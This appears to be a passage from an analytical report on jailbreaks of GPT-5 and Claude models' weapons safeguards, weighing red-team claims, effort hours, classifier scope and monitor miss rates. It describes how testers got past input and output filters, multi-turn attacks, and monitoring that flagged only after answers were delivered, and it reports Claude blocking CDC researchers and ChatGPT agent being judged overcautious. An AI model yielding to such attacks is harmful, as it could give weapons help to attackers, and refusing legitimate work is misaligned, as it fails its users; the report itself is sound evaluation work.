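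The time needed to jailbreak a model can vary greatly by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the UK AI Security Institute's red team, says his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one unnamed model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. He attributes the difference to developers' deliberate work on a narrow set of requests. He thinks this is why a model can look robust in its system card and then quickly appear in social media posts producing something harmful.

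Davies concedes that hours of expert effort are a rough measure, and his team has eventually jailbroken every model it has tested. But a thirtyfold difference means Tenable's four questions are a poor guide to how long a biology jailbreak would take.

### Whether weak refusals weaken the biological case

The demonstrations still plausibly matter for biology. If a few questions about petrol bombs can get past refusal training, a few questions about pathogens might too. In that case, OpenAI's argument that GPT-5 is safe enough to release would depend almost entirely on its classifiers and account bans.

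OpenAI partly accepts this, writing in the system card that it does "not rely solely on this training for safety". Its test results allow a rough estimate of how much safety depends on the other layers. In separate hard tests on biology, the reasoning model answered unsafely 7.9% of the time and the reasoning monitor missed 16.2% of the dangerous material. If the two layers fail independently, about 1.3% of such requests would get past both. If refusal training failed every time, 16.2% would get through, about 13 times as many.

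These figures don't estimate how much dangerous material reaches real users, because the two test sets were different, OpenAI made both unusually difficult, and a prompt that gets past the model may be more likely than average to get past the monitor too. But the calculation shows that even unreliable refusal training greatly reduces how much the classifiers have to catch.

The three demonstrations are weak evidence that refusal training fails this badly in biology. NeuralTrust's success, at least, should not have surprised readers of the system card. OpenAI had tested its models with StrongReject, an academic benchmark that adds known jailbreaks to harmful requests. The fast model, gpt-5-main, gave unsafe answers to 5.2% of the prompts about violence and 6.6% of those about non-violent crime, compared with 0.1% and 0.5% for the reasoning model. One success against the fast model is consistent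 with these results and is weak evidence of how the reasoning model would respond.

Tenable's result could be more awkward for OpenAI because it may contradict Microsoft's pre-release testing. Microsoft's red team found that tailored attacks spread over several messages might occasionally succeed against the reasoning model, but only with "a high degree of effort". Tenable got a petrol bomb recipe with four questions. If the reasoning model wrote it, Microsoft's finding was too optimistic, at least for petrol bombs, but the two results don't conflict if the fast model did.

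The best support for the argument comes from tests that involved biology. According to the system card, UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame the reasoning model's refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting content, but one jailbreak got past every layer. Davies's timings are consistent with these results. If refusal training alone delays an expert by roughly ten minutes, most of the five hours must come from protections specific to biology. Those include both extra training on biology and classifiers, so the timings don't isolate the classifiers' effect.

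The argument is therefore right that, against skilled attackers, OpenAI's biological case depends mainly on the later layers. But the system card had already made this clear, and the public demonstrations add little. They also don't show that those layers are too weak to support the case.

The firms did not test account bans either. A conversation of three or four messages gives OpenAI few chances to notice a user, whereas the attacker in its threat model keeps probing for weeks. OpenAI reported in September that UK AISI had triggered many warnings while developing its later attacks on the full system, and predicted that an ordinary user would eventually have been banned. This was not tested because OpenAI had switched off bans for the team.

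### OpenAI's reply and later changes

OpenAI's public reply was general. A spokesperson told SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* that the company takes steps to reduce malicious use and is "continually improving safeguards", and that GPT-5 had undergone about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) reports that a spokesperson, asked about SPLX, also pointed to the StrongReject tests. In the published remarks, OpenAI did not dispute any of the three results or point out that petrol bombs are outside the scope of its biology monitors.

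StrongReject was a poor test of the methods NeuralTrust and Tenable used. OpenAI's version inserts a known jailbreak into a prompt, while both firms worked over several messages, so a model can do well on the benchmark and still be open to their methods. SPLX's co-founder, Ante Gojsalic, made a broader objection, telling CyberScoop that OpenAI and Microsoft had probably run "a very specific set of tests which are not industry relevant". That is a reasonable complaint from a firm whose customers want a chatbot that stays on topic, but someone worried about biological weapons could say the same of SPLX's tests.

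It is unclear what the 5,000 hours cover. The system card gives more than 5,000 hours as the total for all of GPT-5's red-teaming, by over 400 outside testers and experts. Their subjects included violent attacks and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads) as well as biological weapons. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) cites the figure in its section on biological safeguards, and in September the company described "5000+ hours" as testing of those safeguards. CyberScoop, writing within a week of the release, quoted the card as giving more than 9,000 hours, so OpenAI seems to have changed the number later.

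The card gives hours for only two of its biology exercises, about 380 for one and 80 for the other. Other biology tests must have added to this, but if the 5,000 hours covered every subject, the biology share could be much smaller than the September post implies. In any case, the figure measures how long people looked for weaknesses, so it doesn't refute a firm's finding of one.

Tenable wrote that OpenAI was "implementing fixes" but gave no source. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that the default chat model improved on StrongReject between the versions of 15 August and 3 October. Unsafe answers fell from 5.8% to 3.2% for violence and from 7.4% to 4.3% for non-violent crime. OpenAI made the October update mainly to help the model respond better to people in distress, and did not connect it with the August jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System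 Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the next chat model did better again on the same kind of test. Neither document reports a retest of the three firms' methods.

In May 2026, OpenAI treated one of its fast chat models as High capability in biology for the first time and applied the corresponding safeguards (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). The lack of such safeguards had made gpt-5-chat an unsuitable target for a biology test. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 Instant's replacements as High capability when it announced them in August 2026.

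The May card also describes a new jailbreak test in which the attacker adapts during a conversation, as NeuralTrust and Tenable did. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse on it than the previous chat model. OpenAI called the results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still revising the test.

### How the press reported the results

SecurityWeek reported in a headline that red teams had warned GPT-5 was "nearly unusable" for enterprise. Only SPLX had used that phrase, and it was describing the "raw model", meaning GPT-5 with no system prompt. The headline omits this qualification, which appears in the article.

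CyberScoop went further, running the headline "Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at? Security" and writing in the third paragraph that the model "completely fails on core security and safety metrics". It cited scores of 2.4% for security, 13.6% for safety and 1.7% for business alignment, all from the set-up without a system prompt. With the basic prompt, the scores rose to about 43%, 57% and 43%. CyberScoop mentioned the improvement in a picture caption but did not give the higher scores.

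Security Boulevard subtracted SPLX's overall scores from 100 and presented the results as failure rates, so a score of 11 was reported as an 89% attack success rate. SPLX had not described its overall score as a simple pass rate, and the score also covered behavior unrelated to attacks, such as promoting competitors.

United Nations University's *AI Social Engineering* repeated the failure rates and mistakenly described the basic prompt as "standard ChatGPT safety". SPLX encouraged this mistake by calling the prompt generic in one place and "OpenAI's internal prompt layer" in another. *AI Social Engineering* also suggested that models may become easier to manipulate as they get better at reasoning. The headline of SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* similarly called GPT-5 "More Capable, More Vulnerable".

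SPLX compared only two models, which is too few to support a general rule like that, and broader evidence points slightly the other way. Davies presented data from a competition in which people attacked many models. The more capable models tended to be a little harder to jailbreak, although capability explained only about a tenth of the variation. Davies thought the large difference came from how much work a developer had put into safeguards for a particular subject.

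## The demonstrations against Claude Opus 4 and its successors

The first jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4 were more relevant to its developer's safety claims than the petrol-bomb tests of GPT-5 were, because the testers asked about chemical weapons, the C in CBRN. But at launch the new safeguards covered only biological weapons, so these jailbreaks didn't test them either. The team behind the best-known demonstration admitted this about nine months later. A later claim to have jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 did include smallpox and anthrax, which the safeguards cover, but it came with almost no evidence.

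### Release day

Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for breaking new models soon after they come out, got past Opus 4's protections on the day of its release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude 4 You*, qualified this with "at least for the basic stuff" and wasn't surprised. He thought the ASL-3 protections were meant to make jailbreaks harder to find and easier to detect, and would not stop a determined attacker. He did not report what Pliny had asked, but an Anthropic employee who commented on the post said the attack concerned chemical weapons.

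FAR.AI's demonstration attracted more attention. Gleave (2025), FAR.AI's chief executive, writes in *Building Bridges* that on release day Ian McKenzie, a research engineer there, developed an attack that produced detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. The weapon was the nerve agent sarin. Mowshowitz put the effort at six hours, but that excludes FAR.AI's earlier research into defeating layered defences, which McKenzie drew on.

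Gleave announced the result in a social media thread, which Mowshowitz quoted. The team got past the input filter with one simple, repeatable method, and the system flagged none of their later questions. The output filter was triggered so rarely that they thought at first there wasn't one, and they could usually get around it when it was. FAR.AI did not publish the prompts.

Mowshowitz called this a "universal jailbreak", in quotation marks. Instructions for a single nerve agent don't meet Anthropic's definition of the term, which requires answers to most of the questions in a domain. But the method may have become universal later, because Gleave wrote that FAR.AI had since refined it to work in other domains.

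Gleave also reported that FAR.AI was discussing fixes with Anthropic and would share more after a disclosure period. In its next newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI wrote that it had found critical vulnerabilities in Opus 4's safeguards, including those against CBRN risks, and had worked with Anthropic to mitigate them.

### The missed footnote

The clearest reply from inside Anthropic was an informal comment by the same employee under a copy of Mowshowitz's post on the forum LessWrong. The employee quoted the footnote that limited the safeguards to biological weapons and pointed out that neither Pliny's attack nor FAR.AI's was in scope. Another reader wondered whether Anthropic had added the footnote after the jailbreaks, but found it in the earliest archived copies of the announcement, so any such edit would have had to happen early on release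 day.

Few people seem to have noticed this exchange. FAR.AI's newsletter for that quarter still described McKenzie's attack as bypassing "Claude's ASL-3 protections" and did not mention the limit.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a looser version. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He counted resistance to jailbreaks as a partial success of the old policy. He thought the company would not have achieved as much without that policy, though he was "pretty uncertain" whether the result had been worth the effort.

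Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He believed that about ten hours of work would jailbreak basically any model, and he linked to FAR.AI's announcement. A commenter named Drake replied that the announcement concerned a chemical weapon, which the footnote had excluded. Habryka answered that he had looked for this objection everywhere the announcement had appeared and hadn't found it, and that he might be wrong.

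One of the testers then joined the thread and said that Drake was right. The tester said the team had missed the footnote when it wrote the announcement and had not meant to mislead anyone. In the same comment, the tester said that a later method did work on biology, and that the team had reported it and Anthropic had patched it.

The correction helps explain why the output filter triggered so little. It probably seemed weak to the testers mainly because it was trained to detect content about biological weapons, not nerve agents. The safeguards still caught some requests about chemistry. The team had to get past the input filter, and Anthropic said in its announcement that its measures often blocked even a request for sarin's chemical formula.

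### How good a defence the footnote is

The sarin result cannot fairly be called a failure of a biology classifier, so Anthropic's defence is sound as far as the safeguards are concerned. Anthropic published the limit on their scope at release, before it could have known what the testers would ask. It later explained that it had started with biology because one pathogen could cause a pandemic. The model's system card likewise covers chemical risks briefly and biological risks at length.

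The defence is weaker for the claim that most people read. In the announcement, Anthropic presented the new measures as limiting misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons alike. In the summary of its safeguards report, it argued that its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard "with respect to CBRN capabilities". The announcement also gave the formula for sarin as an example of something the measures were not meant to stop. Readers would naturally infer that the measures were meant to stop more detailed help with sarin.

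The people who missed the footnote were experienced readers of this kind of document. FAR.AI tests safeguards professionally, and Habryka has argued with Anthropic's staff about the policy for years. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the release at length, described the classifiers as looking for a narrow class of CBRN content. The footnote was accurate, but it excluded three of the four CBRN categories from the claim and should have appeared beside it.

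Anthropic's evidence on effort complicates the question of scope. Its figures of at least 33 hours, and 50 on average, came from a public challenge about chemical weapons. McKenzie needed six hours on the same broad subject, which might suggest that the released system was several times easier to break than the one Anthropic had advertised.

That comparison is unfair to Anthropic, because the challenge tested guards on a subject they were built to cover and McKenzie's attack did not. He also wanted instructions for one agent, while the challenge required answers to eight questions. The six hours therefore don't refute the 33, or show whether figures from a chemistry challenge apply to biology guards, which remains a weak point in Anthropic's evidence.

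The demonstration counts against the claim that Opus 4 was robust to persistent attempts to misuse it for CBRN weapons. For chemical weapons, most of the resistance had to come from refusal training, which one engineer bypassed in a working day. Anthropic could reply that this matters little because, according to the same footnote, biological weapons account for "the vast majority of the risk". That may well be true, but a judgment about how dangerous the weapons are doesn't make the model robust to misuse for chemical weapons.

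Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still uses the broad label, treating chemical and biological weapons as a single threat. Its summary table lists real-time classifier guards among the protections but has no note on which of the two they cover, so a tester who read only the summary could repeat FAR.AI's mistake.

### Whether the sarin instructions would have worked

Gleave called the instructions detailed, but he didn't mention in his newsletter that a chemist had checked them. One commenter in the LessWrong thread had read a sarin recipe from a well-known jailbreak, apparently this one, and found parts of it silly. The recipe seemed to allow a week or two for a step that the commenter thought would take an afternoon at most. The commenter also doubted that an ordinary buyer could simply order the ingredients.

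These are one reader's impressions, and a bad timetable doesn't prove that the chemistry was wrong. The same commenter raised a more serious problem. Someone who keeps rewording a question until the model answers may end up with half a dozen different recipes. A chemist could tell which is right, but the novices Anthropic was worried about might have no way to.

A classifier that lets through text it was supposed to block has failed, even if the text contains errors. Classifiers detect forbidden content without testing whether a recipe works, so one that misses a flawed recipe would probably miss a good one. Accuracy matters much more for uplift. Because the classifiers were not built to block sarin recipes, FAR.AI's result mainly shows that a user could get chemical-weapons help from Opus 4, and its seriousness depends on how good that help was.

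To find out, a chemist could grade answers to the same questions from the jailbroken model and from a version without safeguards, not knowing which were which. If the jailbroken answers were worse, the jailbreak had damaged the model, and if both sets were poor, the model didn't know enough in the first place. Gleave reported no such comparison.

Mowshowitz asked how Anthropic would protect the longer instructions for something worse if it couldn't keep the model from giving away sarin's formula. He answered that, as he understood Anthropic's strategy, a long project gives the defences many more chances to work, because each step might fail, need a new jailbreak or attract attention. An attacker with a 5% chance of being caught at each of 30 questions, for example, would have a 79% chance of being caught by the end.

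Mowshowitz thought this would probably work out, but he worried that the distinctions were "not fully real". The assumptions behind the arithmetic support his caution. One is that someone is watching and will act, but Anthropic later gave less priority to scanning stored conversations. Another is that the attacker asks many separate questions, but an attacker who got a complete plan in one sitting would face the 5% risk only once.

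### The same jailbreak with anthrax

A small experiment from June 2025 provides more evidence about the biology safeguards than either release-day attack. In *Jailbreaking Claude 4 and Other Frontier Language Models*, Sullivan (2025) tried one jailbreak on models from several companies. He used six requests about pipe bombs, anthrax, uranium enrichment, defrauding elderly people, a cyberattack on a public utility, and planning a terrorist attack. He sent each request to each model ten times and had a language model score the answers from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful).

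The Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most harmful answers, although Claude Sonnet 4 did better when it reasoned at length first. OpenAI's models were among the hardest to break. The Claude models gave almost nothing harmful when Sullivan asked them directly, without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak defeated their refusal training.

The anthrax request was the exception on Opus 4. The model gave no response, which Sullivan thought was probably due to Anthropic's classifiers, and he left the request out of the results. The same jailbreak did produce anthrax instructions elsewhere in the experiment.

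Sullivan's result is what we would expect if refusal training fails on many subjects while the biology guard holds. It is useful because he kept the jailbreak the same and changed only the subject, a comparison missing from the tests by Pliny and FAR.AI. It also shows that an average can mislead, since Opus 4 looked like one of the least safe models in the experiment even though Sullivan got nothing from it on the one request its new guards were meant to stop.

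The experiment is still a weak test of the safeguards. If all ten anthrax attempts failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Sullivan also did not adapt his method to get past a classifier, as a determined attacker would. He warned that his automatic scoring was probably too severe, especially for Opus 4. That would make the model's failures on other subjects look worse than they were, but it doesn't affect the missing anthrax answers.

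Sullivan withheld his prompts and sent the details to Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

### Thirty minutes with Opus 4.6

In February 2026 AIM Intelligence, a security company in Seoul, announced that it had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.6 within 30 minutes of the model's release. If true, this is much more serious than the sarin demonstration, because Opus 4.6 ran under ASL-3 and the company said it had obtained instructions for smallpox. The average time spent in Anthropic's challenge was 100 times as long.

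CIO Influence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* gives the fullest account, though it reads like a company announcement. It lists the subjects as sarin and smallpox in the opening, but as anthrax and smallpox later. It calls the answers "actionable, step-by-step guidance", then describes them more cautiously as "crossing into procedural framing", a phrase that could apply to a general outline of how a laboratory handles a virus.

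The article contains no extract from the answers, even a censored one. It doesn't give the number of questions or attempts, or mention any expert review or reply from Anthropic. It also doesn't report that AIM Intelligence told Anthropic about the method before announcing it.

These omissions matter more for smallpox than for a petrol bomb. If a model provides almost any recipe for a petrol bomb, its refusal training has failed. But a great deal of information about smallpox is harmless history or ordinary virology, and Anthropic designed its safeguards to allow much of it. To show that a safeguard failed, AIM Intelligence would need someone who knows both the subject and Anthropic's rules to confirm that the rules prohibited the answer.

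The company's explanation for its success is also incomplete. It argued that a "near-universal" jailbreak had become possible because the new model refused fewer queries about AI safety research, 14% compared with about 60% before, according to Anthropic's own figures. But those figures measure how often the main model refuses, and a more compliant model would not by itself get smallpox instructions past the classifier guards.

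The article doesn't define "near-universal" beyond success on "multiple sensitive topics". A method that gets one answer on each of five subjects might look universal to a security company but fall well short of Anthropic's definition.

The sarin part of the claim is easy to believe. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reported that Anthropic's own testers had already seen the model do this. The model was operating a computer through its graphical interface, where Anthropic concluded that its standard training was probably less effective. AIM Intelligence may well have found another weakness in refusal training. The smallpox part could be true only if the classifiers had also failed, and AIM Intelligence gave no evidence that they had.

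AIM Intelligence, like the firms that tested GPT-5, sells AI security products. A few weeks earlier it had announced jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3 Pro in under five minutes and getting the model to produce a presentation mocking its own failure. That stunt was plainly aimed at publicity, though this doesn't make the Opus claim false.

Cisco later made a similar claim about several developers' models. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that the company's researchers got past the bioweapon guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. Cisco did test the relevant subject, but the article describes the answers as "information about biological weapons", which could mean anything from an encyclopedia entry to a production method. The success rate is hard to interpret without knowing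 which of these counted as success. The same article reports that Claude had blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, so even if Cisco was right, the guardrails were not simply too lax.

### Pliny and Claude Fable 5

Pliny announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the month Anthropic released it. The announcement would count as a break of the biology safeguards only if a substantive biology answer supported it. A separate Fable 5 jailbreak that month led the US government to restrict the model under an export control. That jailbreak concerned finding and fixing software flaws, as Willison reported, and did not involve biology.

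Pliny's earlier record is inconclusive. The Opus 4 attack was about chemistry. In the LessWrong thread of early 2026, a participant asked Pliny about getting past the classifiers and posted the reply. The participant was "not fully confident this counts", although Pliny seemed to think it did.

FAR.AI, which had broken Opus 4 in a day, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) that the newer Fable 5 had withstood every attack it ran, with no universal jailbreak found for less than an estimated $14,000. This doesn't contradict Pliny, because FAR.AI was looking for a method that worked reliably on chemical, biological or cyber attacks, while a public demonstration needs only one striking answer.

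### What a public demonstration can settle

One well-documented jailbreak is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but not how often that happens, because people rarely report unsuccessful attempts on Claude. It also shows little about how difficult the jailbreak was unless the tester counts all the preparation, which in McKenzie's case included a research project.

Habryka and Drake disagreed about whether a single answer matters even when it is genuine. Habryka accepted that nobody had published an easy universal jailbreak, and reasoned that if one were easy to find, someone would post it and everyone else could paste it in. But he thought a serious attacker would jailbreak the model himself, one question at a time, and that ten hours was trivial compared with the work of building a weapon. Drake agreed that the focus on universal jailbreaks was not well justified against such an attacker,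 but guessed that dangerous pathogens would be significantly harder than sarin, especially with the much better classifiers of 2026.

The disagreement depends on how many questions the attacker has to ask. If he needs answers to 30 and each takes ten hours, jailbreaking alone will take him 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks of full-time work. That is a real obstacle for a novice, and another commenter pointed out that the failed attempts would make him easier to catch. If one method keeps working, he spends the ten hours only once, but then he has found something close to a universal jailbreak. Habryka's argument is strongest for an attacker who needs only two or three answers, such as an expert stuck on a particular step.

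Public demonstrations are badly suited to measuring this, because a tester who wanted to prove that a biology safeguard had failed would have to publish the text it exists to block, and responsible testers won't. They can still publish the number of questions, the hours of work, an expert's grade and the developer's confirmation without revealing anything dangerous. The published account of AIM Intelligence's smallpox claim includes only one of these, the hours of work.

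## Structured tests with biological questions

After the sarin demonstration, FAR.AI tested Claude Opus 4 again with questions about biological weapons, which the new safeguards did cover, and got past those safeguards too. This is the best-documented break of a biology safeguard from 2025, because the team used a fixed set of questions and counted the answers. Other testers put biology questions to OpenAI's models before release, and in 2026 FAR.AI ran the same test on the flagship models of four companies. Skilled testers kept finding ways through, but they needed more and more time.

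### Opus 4 and the hundred questions

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that one reusable approach drew harmful answers from Opus 4 to 79 of 100 questions about biological weapons. When the team let a language model reword the questions, Opus 4 answered all 100. McKenzie is the engineer who had produced the sarin instructions. Several of his co-authors work at UK AISI, which funded the research, so the paper is independent of Anthropic but not of the British government's testing.

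The jailbreak was universal by Anthropic's definition, which requires answers to a majority of questions in a domain. Given the sample of 100, the true rate on similar questions was probably between 70% and 86%. With rewording, the approach would also have met the stricter standard of Anthropic's earlier tests, which required an answer to every question.

It is less clear that the jailbreak was *highly effective*, because that depends on how much of the model's ability remained intact. McKenzie and colleagues did not compare the answers with those of a helpful-only version of Opus 4. They report that Anthropic accepted the answers were harmful, but harmful answers can still be lower in quality than those the helpful-only version would have given.

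The team reported the jailbreak privately, so it was not publicly known in Anthropic's sense and adds no days to Anthropic's forecast of how often attackers would have a working public method.

The effort required supports Anthropic. One of the testers later recalled on LessWrong that the biology work took about 40 person-hours, whereas McKenzie had needed six hours for sarin. The tasks differed, since the biology method worked on many questions and the sarin attack produced instructions for one weapon, but the same organisation still needed several times as long on the subject that the guards covered. Forty hours is also between the minimum of 33 and the average of 50 in Anthropic's public challenge, which suggests that the challenge's figures, which came from chemistry questions, roughly hold for biology too. However, the 40 hours is a recollection and probably leaves out the team's earlier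 research on layered defences.

The team ran the test with Opus 4's thinking mode off, so the model didn't reason before answering. Reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the 79% might have been lower with thinking on. The result still matters because users could choose the mode, and an attacker would choose the weaker one.

A better defence for Anthropic is that the testers worked under easier conditions than an attacker would. They had the company's approval, and McKenzie and colleagues write that without it Anthropic would have banned their account for the number of harmful requests they sent while developing the method. An attacker would have had to keep opening new accounts or work much more cautiously, and either would have taken longer.

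It is uncertain how much account bans would slow an attacker. Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive and one of the paper's authors, considers them a weak defence for now because resellers make new accounts cheap, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant*, the notes to a 2026 podcast interview. A ban is also most likely while someone is still developing a jailbreak and failing often. Anyone given the finished method could skip that stage. Anthropic had not listed bans among its ASL-3 measures, so it would be awkward for the company to rely on them to defend the ASL-3 standard.

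Anthropic's red-teaming criterion required that attackers with realistic resources be highly unlikely to get dangerous information consistently. Getting answers to 79 of 100 questions counts as consistent, and a determined attacker could put in 40 hours of skilled work. Because the team did not use an ordinary account, the result does not refute the claim that Opus 4 met this criterion, but it is the strongest evidence against it. Anthropic's best reply depends on a ban that nobody tested.

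### GPT-5 and the late alarm

McKenzie and colleagues also got GPT-5 to answer harmful questions about biological weapons, even with its reasoning set to the maximum. They don't report how many questions they asked or the success rate, so the result proves that the safeguards could fail but not that the method was universal.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged the conversation only after the user had received the full answer. Stricter screening then blocked more of the user's requests, but the team found that it could also get around this restriction. The team argues that even if OpenAI fixed that weakness, a user could still get one dangerous answer, which might supply a missing piece to someone also using other models and sources.

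In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI also made a claim separate from the one about robustness: if its other protections fail to block harmful help, it will be able to "detect and respond" before the misuse leads to severe harm. The flag supports the claim about detection. The workaround is evidence against the claim about timely response, but it is not conclusive because the paper does not report whether OpenAI's human reviewers would have caught a user who kept starting again.

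OpenAI described FAR.AI's work on GPT-5 in milder terms. In 80 hours of testing over one week before the release, FAR.AI found several partial weaknesses but no jailbreak that evaded every layer of safeguards and still produced good answers. One possible attack got past the monitoring but made the answers much worse. One general-purpose technique got past some of the layers but would have triggered action against the account.

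That last technique may be the attack in the paper, or an early form of it. If so, OpenAI counted it as only a partial failure because the alarm went off, while McKenzie and colleagues called it "a clear breach of multiple safeguards" because the model's answer got through. Both descriptions would be accurate. The alarm matters more if an attacker needs months of help, but it comes too late if an expert needs only one answer.

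Both companies accepted that the answers FAR.AI obtained were harmful, and both patched some of the flaws.

### What other testers found before release

For its own testing of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI recruited 16 experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety and asked them to score as highly as they could on a list of biological risks. They submitted 179 reports and considered 110 of them unsafe. Only 16 of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk, and OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. In another 25, the red-teamers complained that the model had been too cautious.

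FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three weaknesses, each of which let an attacker bypass some of the safeguard layers but not all. It judged the product more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a similar way. It also warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system.

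For GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks over ten days. In about 380 hours of work, they reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI considered only three specific enough to be of practical use for developing a weapon, and concluded that its monitor would have blocked all three.

The Gray Swan campaign produced 277 successful reports, which OpenAI sorted into six types of jailbreak. OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each type and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. It attributed the other two to grading errors, so by OpenAI's count the monitor missed nothing. With only 58 examples, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, and higher if examples of the same type tend to succeed or fail together. The same monitor had missed 16.2% of the dangerous material in OpenAI's deliberately difficult test set.

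Finding that a monitor would have blocked an old answer is also weaker evidence than seeing it block one during an attack, because the old attacks were designed to get past the model. An attacker who saw the monitor stop an answer would change the attack and try again. OpenAI reported that participants in the Gray Swan campaign were blocked once every four messages on average, which would still slow an attacker down and give the company many chances to notice them.

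Another campaign compared GPT-5 with o3, which OpenAI had not treated as a High capability model. Red-teamers tried to create harmful conversations with both and judged GPT-5 safer 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The improvement was real but modest for a model that OpenAI released under a stricter standard, so most of the added protection had to come from the safeguards around the model.

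### The government institutes

UK AISI got further than any other tester whose results appear in OpenAI's system cards. In May 2025, it began testing o3 and an early version of OpenAI's safeguards, using biology questions that OpenAI supplied. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. UK AISI also found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of GPT-5's safeguards. OpenAI was still patching it when the GPT-5 system card was published.

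By September, UK AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described flaws in the product's configuration that let harmful material enter or leave without moderation. Such flaws reveal little about how good a classifier is, but an attacker could still use them to get around it.

OpenAI's fixes made the product safer but the test results harder to interpret. The LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* objected that because OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities red-teamers found, outsiders could not tell how hard it would be to find new ones. The seven patched attacks show that OpenAI responds to reports, and also that the first versions of its safeguards had at least seven vulnerabilities.

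OpenAI later reported UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the work and that, by the end, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques. OpenAI did not say how many hours such an attack took, and an outsider without the institute's privileged access would probably have needed longer than the institute did.

OpenAI also gave the American institute, CAISI, early access to test ChatGPT agent's biology safeguards, but did not publish any biology result from that testing. The CAISI findings that OpenAI announced in September 2025 were about computer security. CAISI found a way to take over the computer that the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites, which worked about half the time. The flaw was serious, but it does not count as a biology jailbreak because it did not involve getting dangerous biological information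 out of the model.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It describes these as techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, a looser definition than Anthropic's. Anthropic had given the institute access to its classifiers, so the finding presumably covers Claude.

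The institute also found that the time experts needed for a biological jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

UK AISI compared only two models, which it did not name in its summary, and limited its claim to certain models and kinds of request. The 40-fold rise therefore shows that a developer can make this much progress in six months, but not that developers in general did. Seven hours is also only one long working day for an expert. It would keep out casual users, but it would barely delay a group that was prepared to spend months on a weapon and had someone with the necessary skill.

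### Effort over successive models

| Model | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (2025) | FAR.AI | About 40 person-hours | Harmful answers to 79 of 100 questions |
| ChatGPT agent (2025) | FAR.AI | 40 hours | Three partial weaknesses |
| GPT-5 (2025) | FAR.AI | 80 hours | Partial weaknesses, and one possible full bypass with poor answers |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 19 biologists | About 380 hours | Three useful jailbreaks of the model, none past the monitor |
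| Two unnamed models, six months apart | UK AISI | Minutes, then several hours | Universal jailbreaks of both |

These figures measure different things. The 40 hours for Opus 4 and UK AISI's times are how long it took to succeed. The other figures are how long people worked without complete success, and nobody knows how much more time they would have needed. The testers also had different access and expertise. UK AISI often knew how the safeguards worked, while the 19 biologists knew the subject but varied in their experience attacking models.

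FAR.AI had already broken Opus 4 on chemistry before it turned to biology, while its whole test of ChatGPT agent lasted 40 hours. The table therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT agent was safer than Opus 4, even though 40 hours were enough to break Opus 4 and not ChatGPT agent.

The Cognitive Revolution reports Gleave's view that by 2026 breaking OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took a determined expert weeks. Two working weeks would be 80 hours, twice what his team had needed for biology on Opus 4. Gleave has studied how to attack AI systems for about a decade, and for most of that time he believed that attackers would keep the advantage. He now thinks defenders have the advantage on this particular problem, because a model can't give long, detailed help with a weapon without understanding the request, which gives a monitor plenty to detect. FAR.AI works closely with the developers, but Gleave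 is a fairly credible witness because his current view goes against his own earlier work.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

The first attempt to compare companies under the same conditions came in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes FAR.AI's test of Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The team combined 67 known jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A computer chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

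The test had 72 questions on each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half openly stated a harmful purpose. The other half asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, and two outside experts checked each of these questions.

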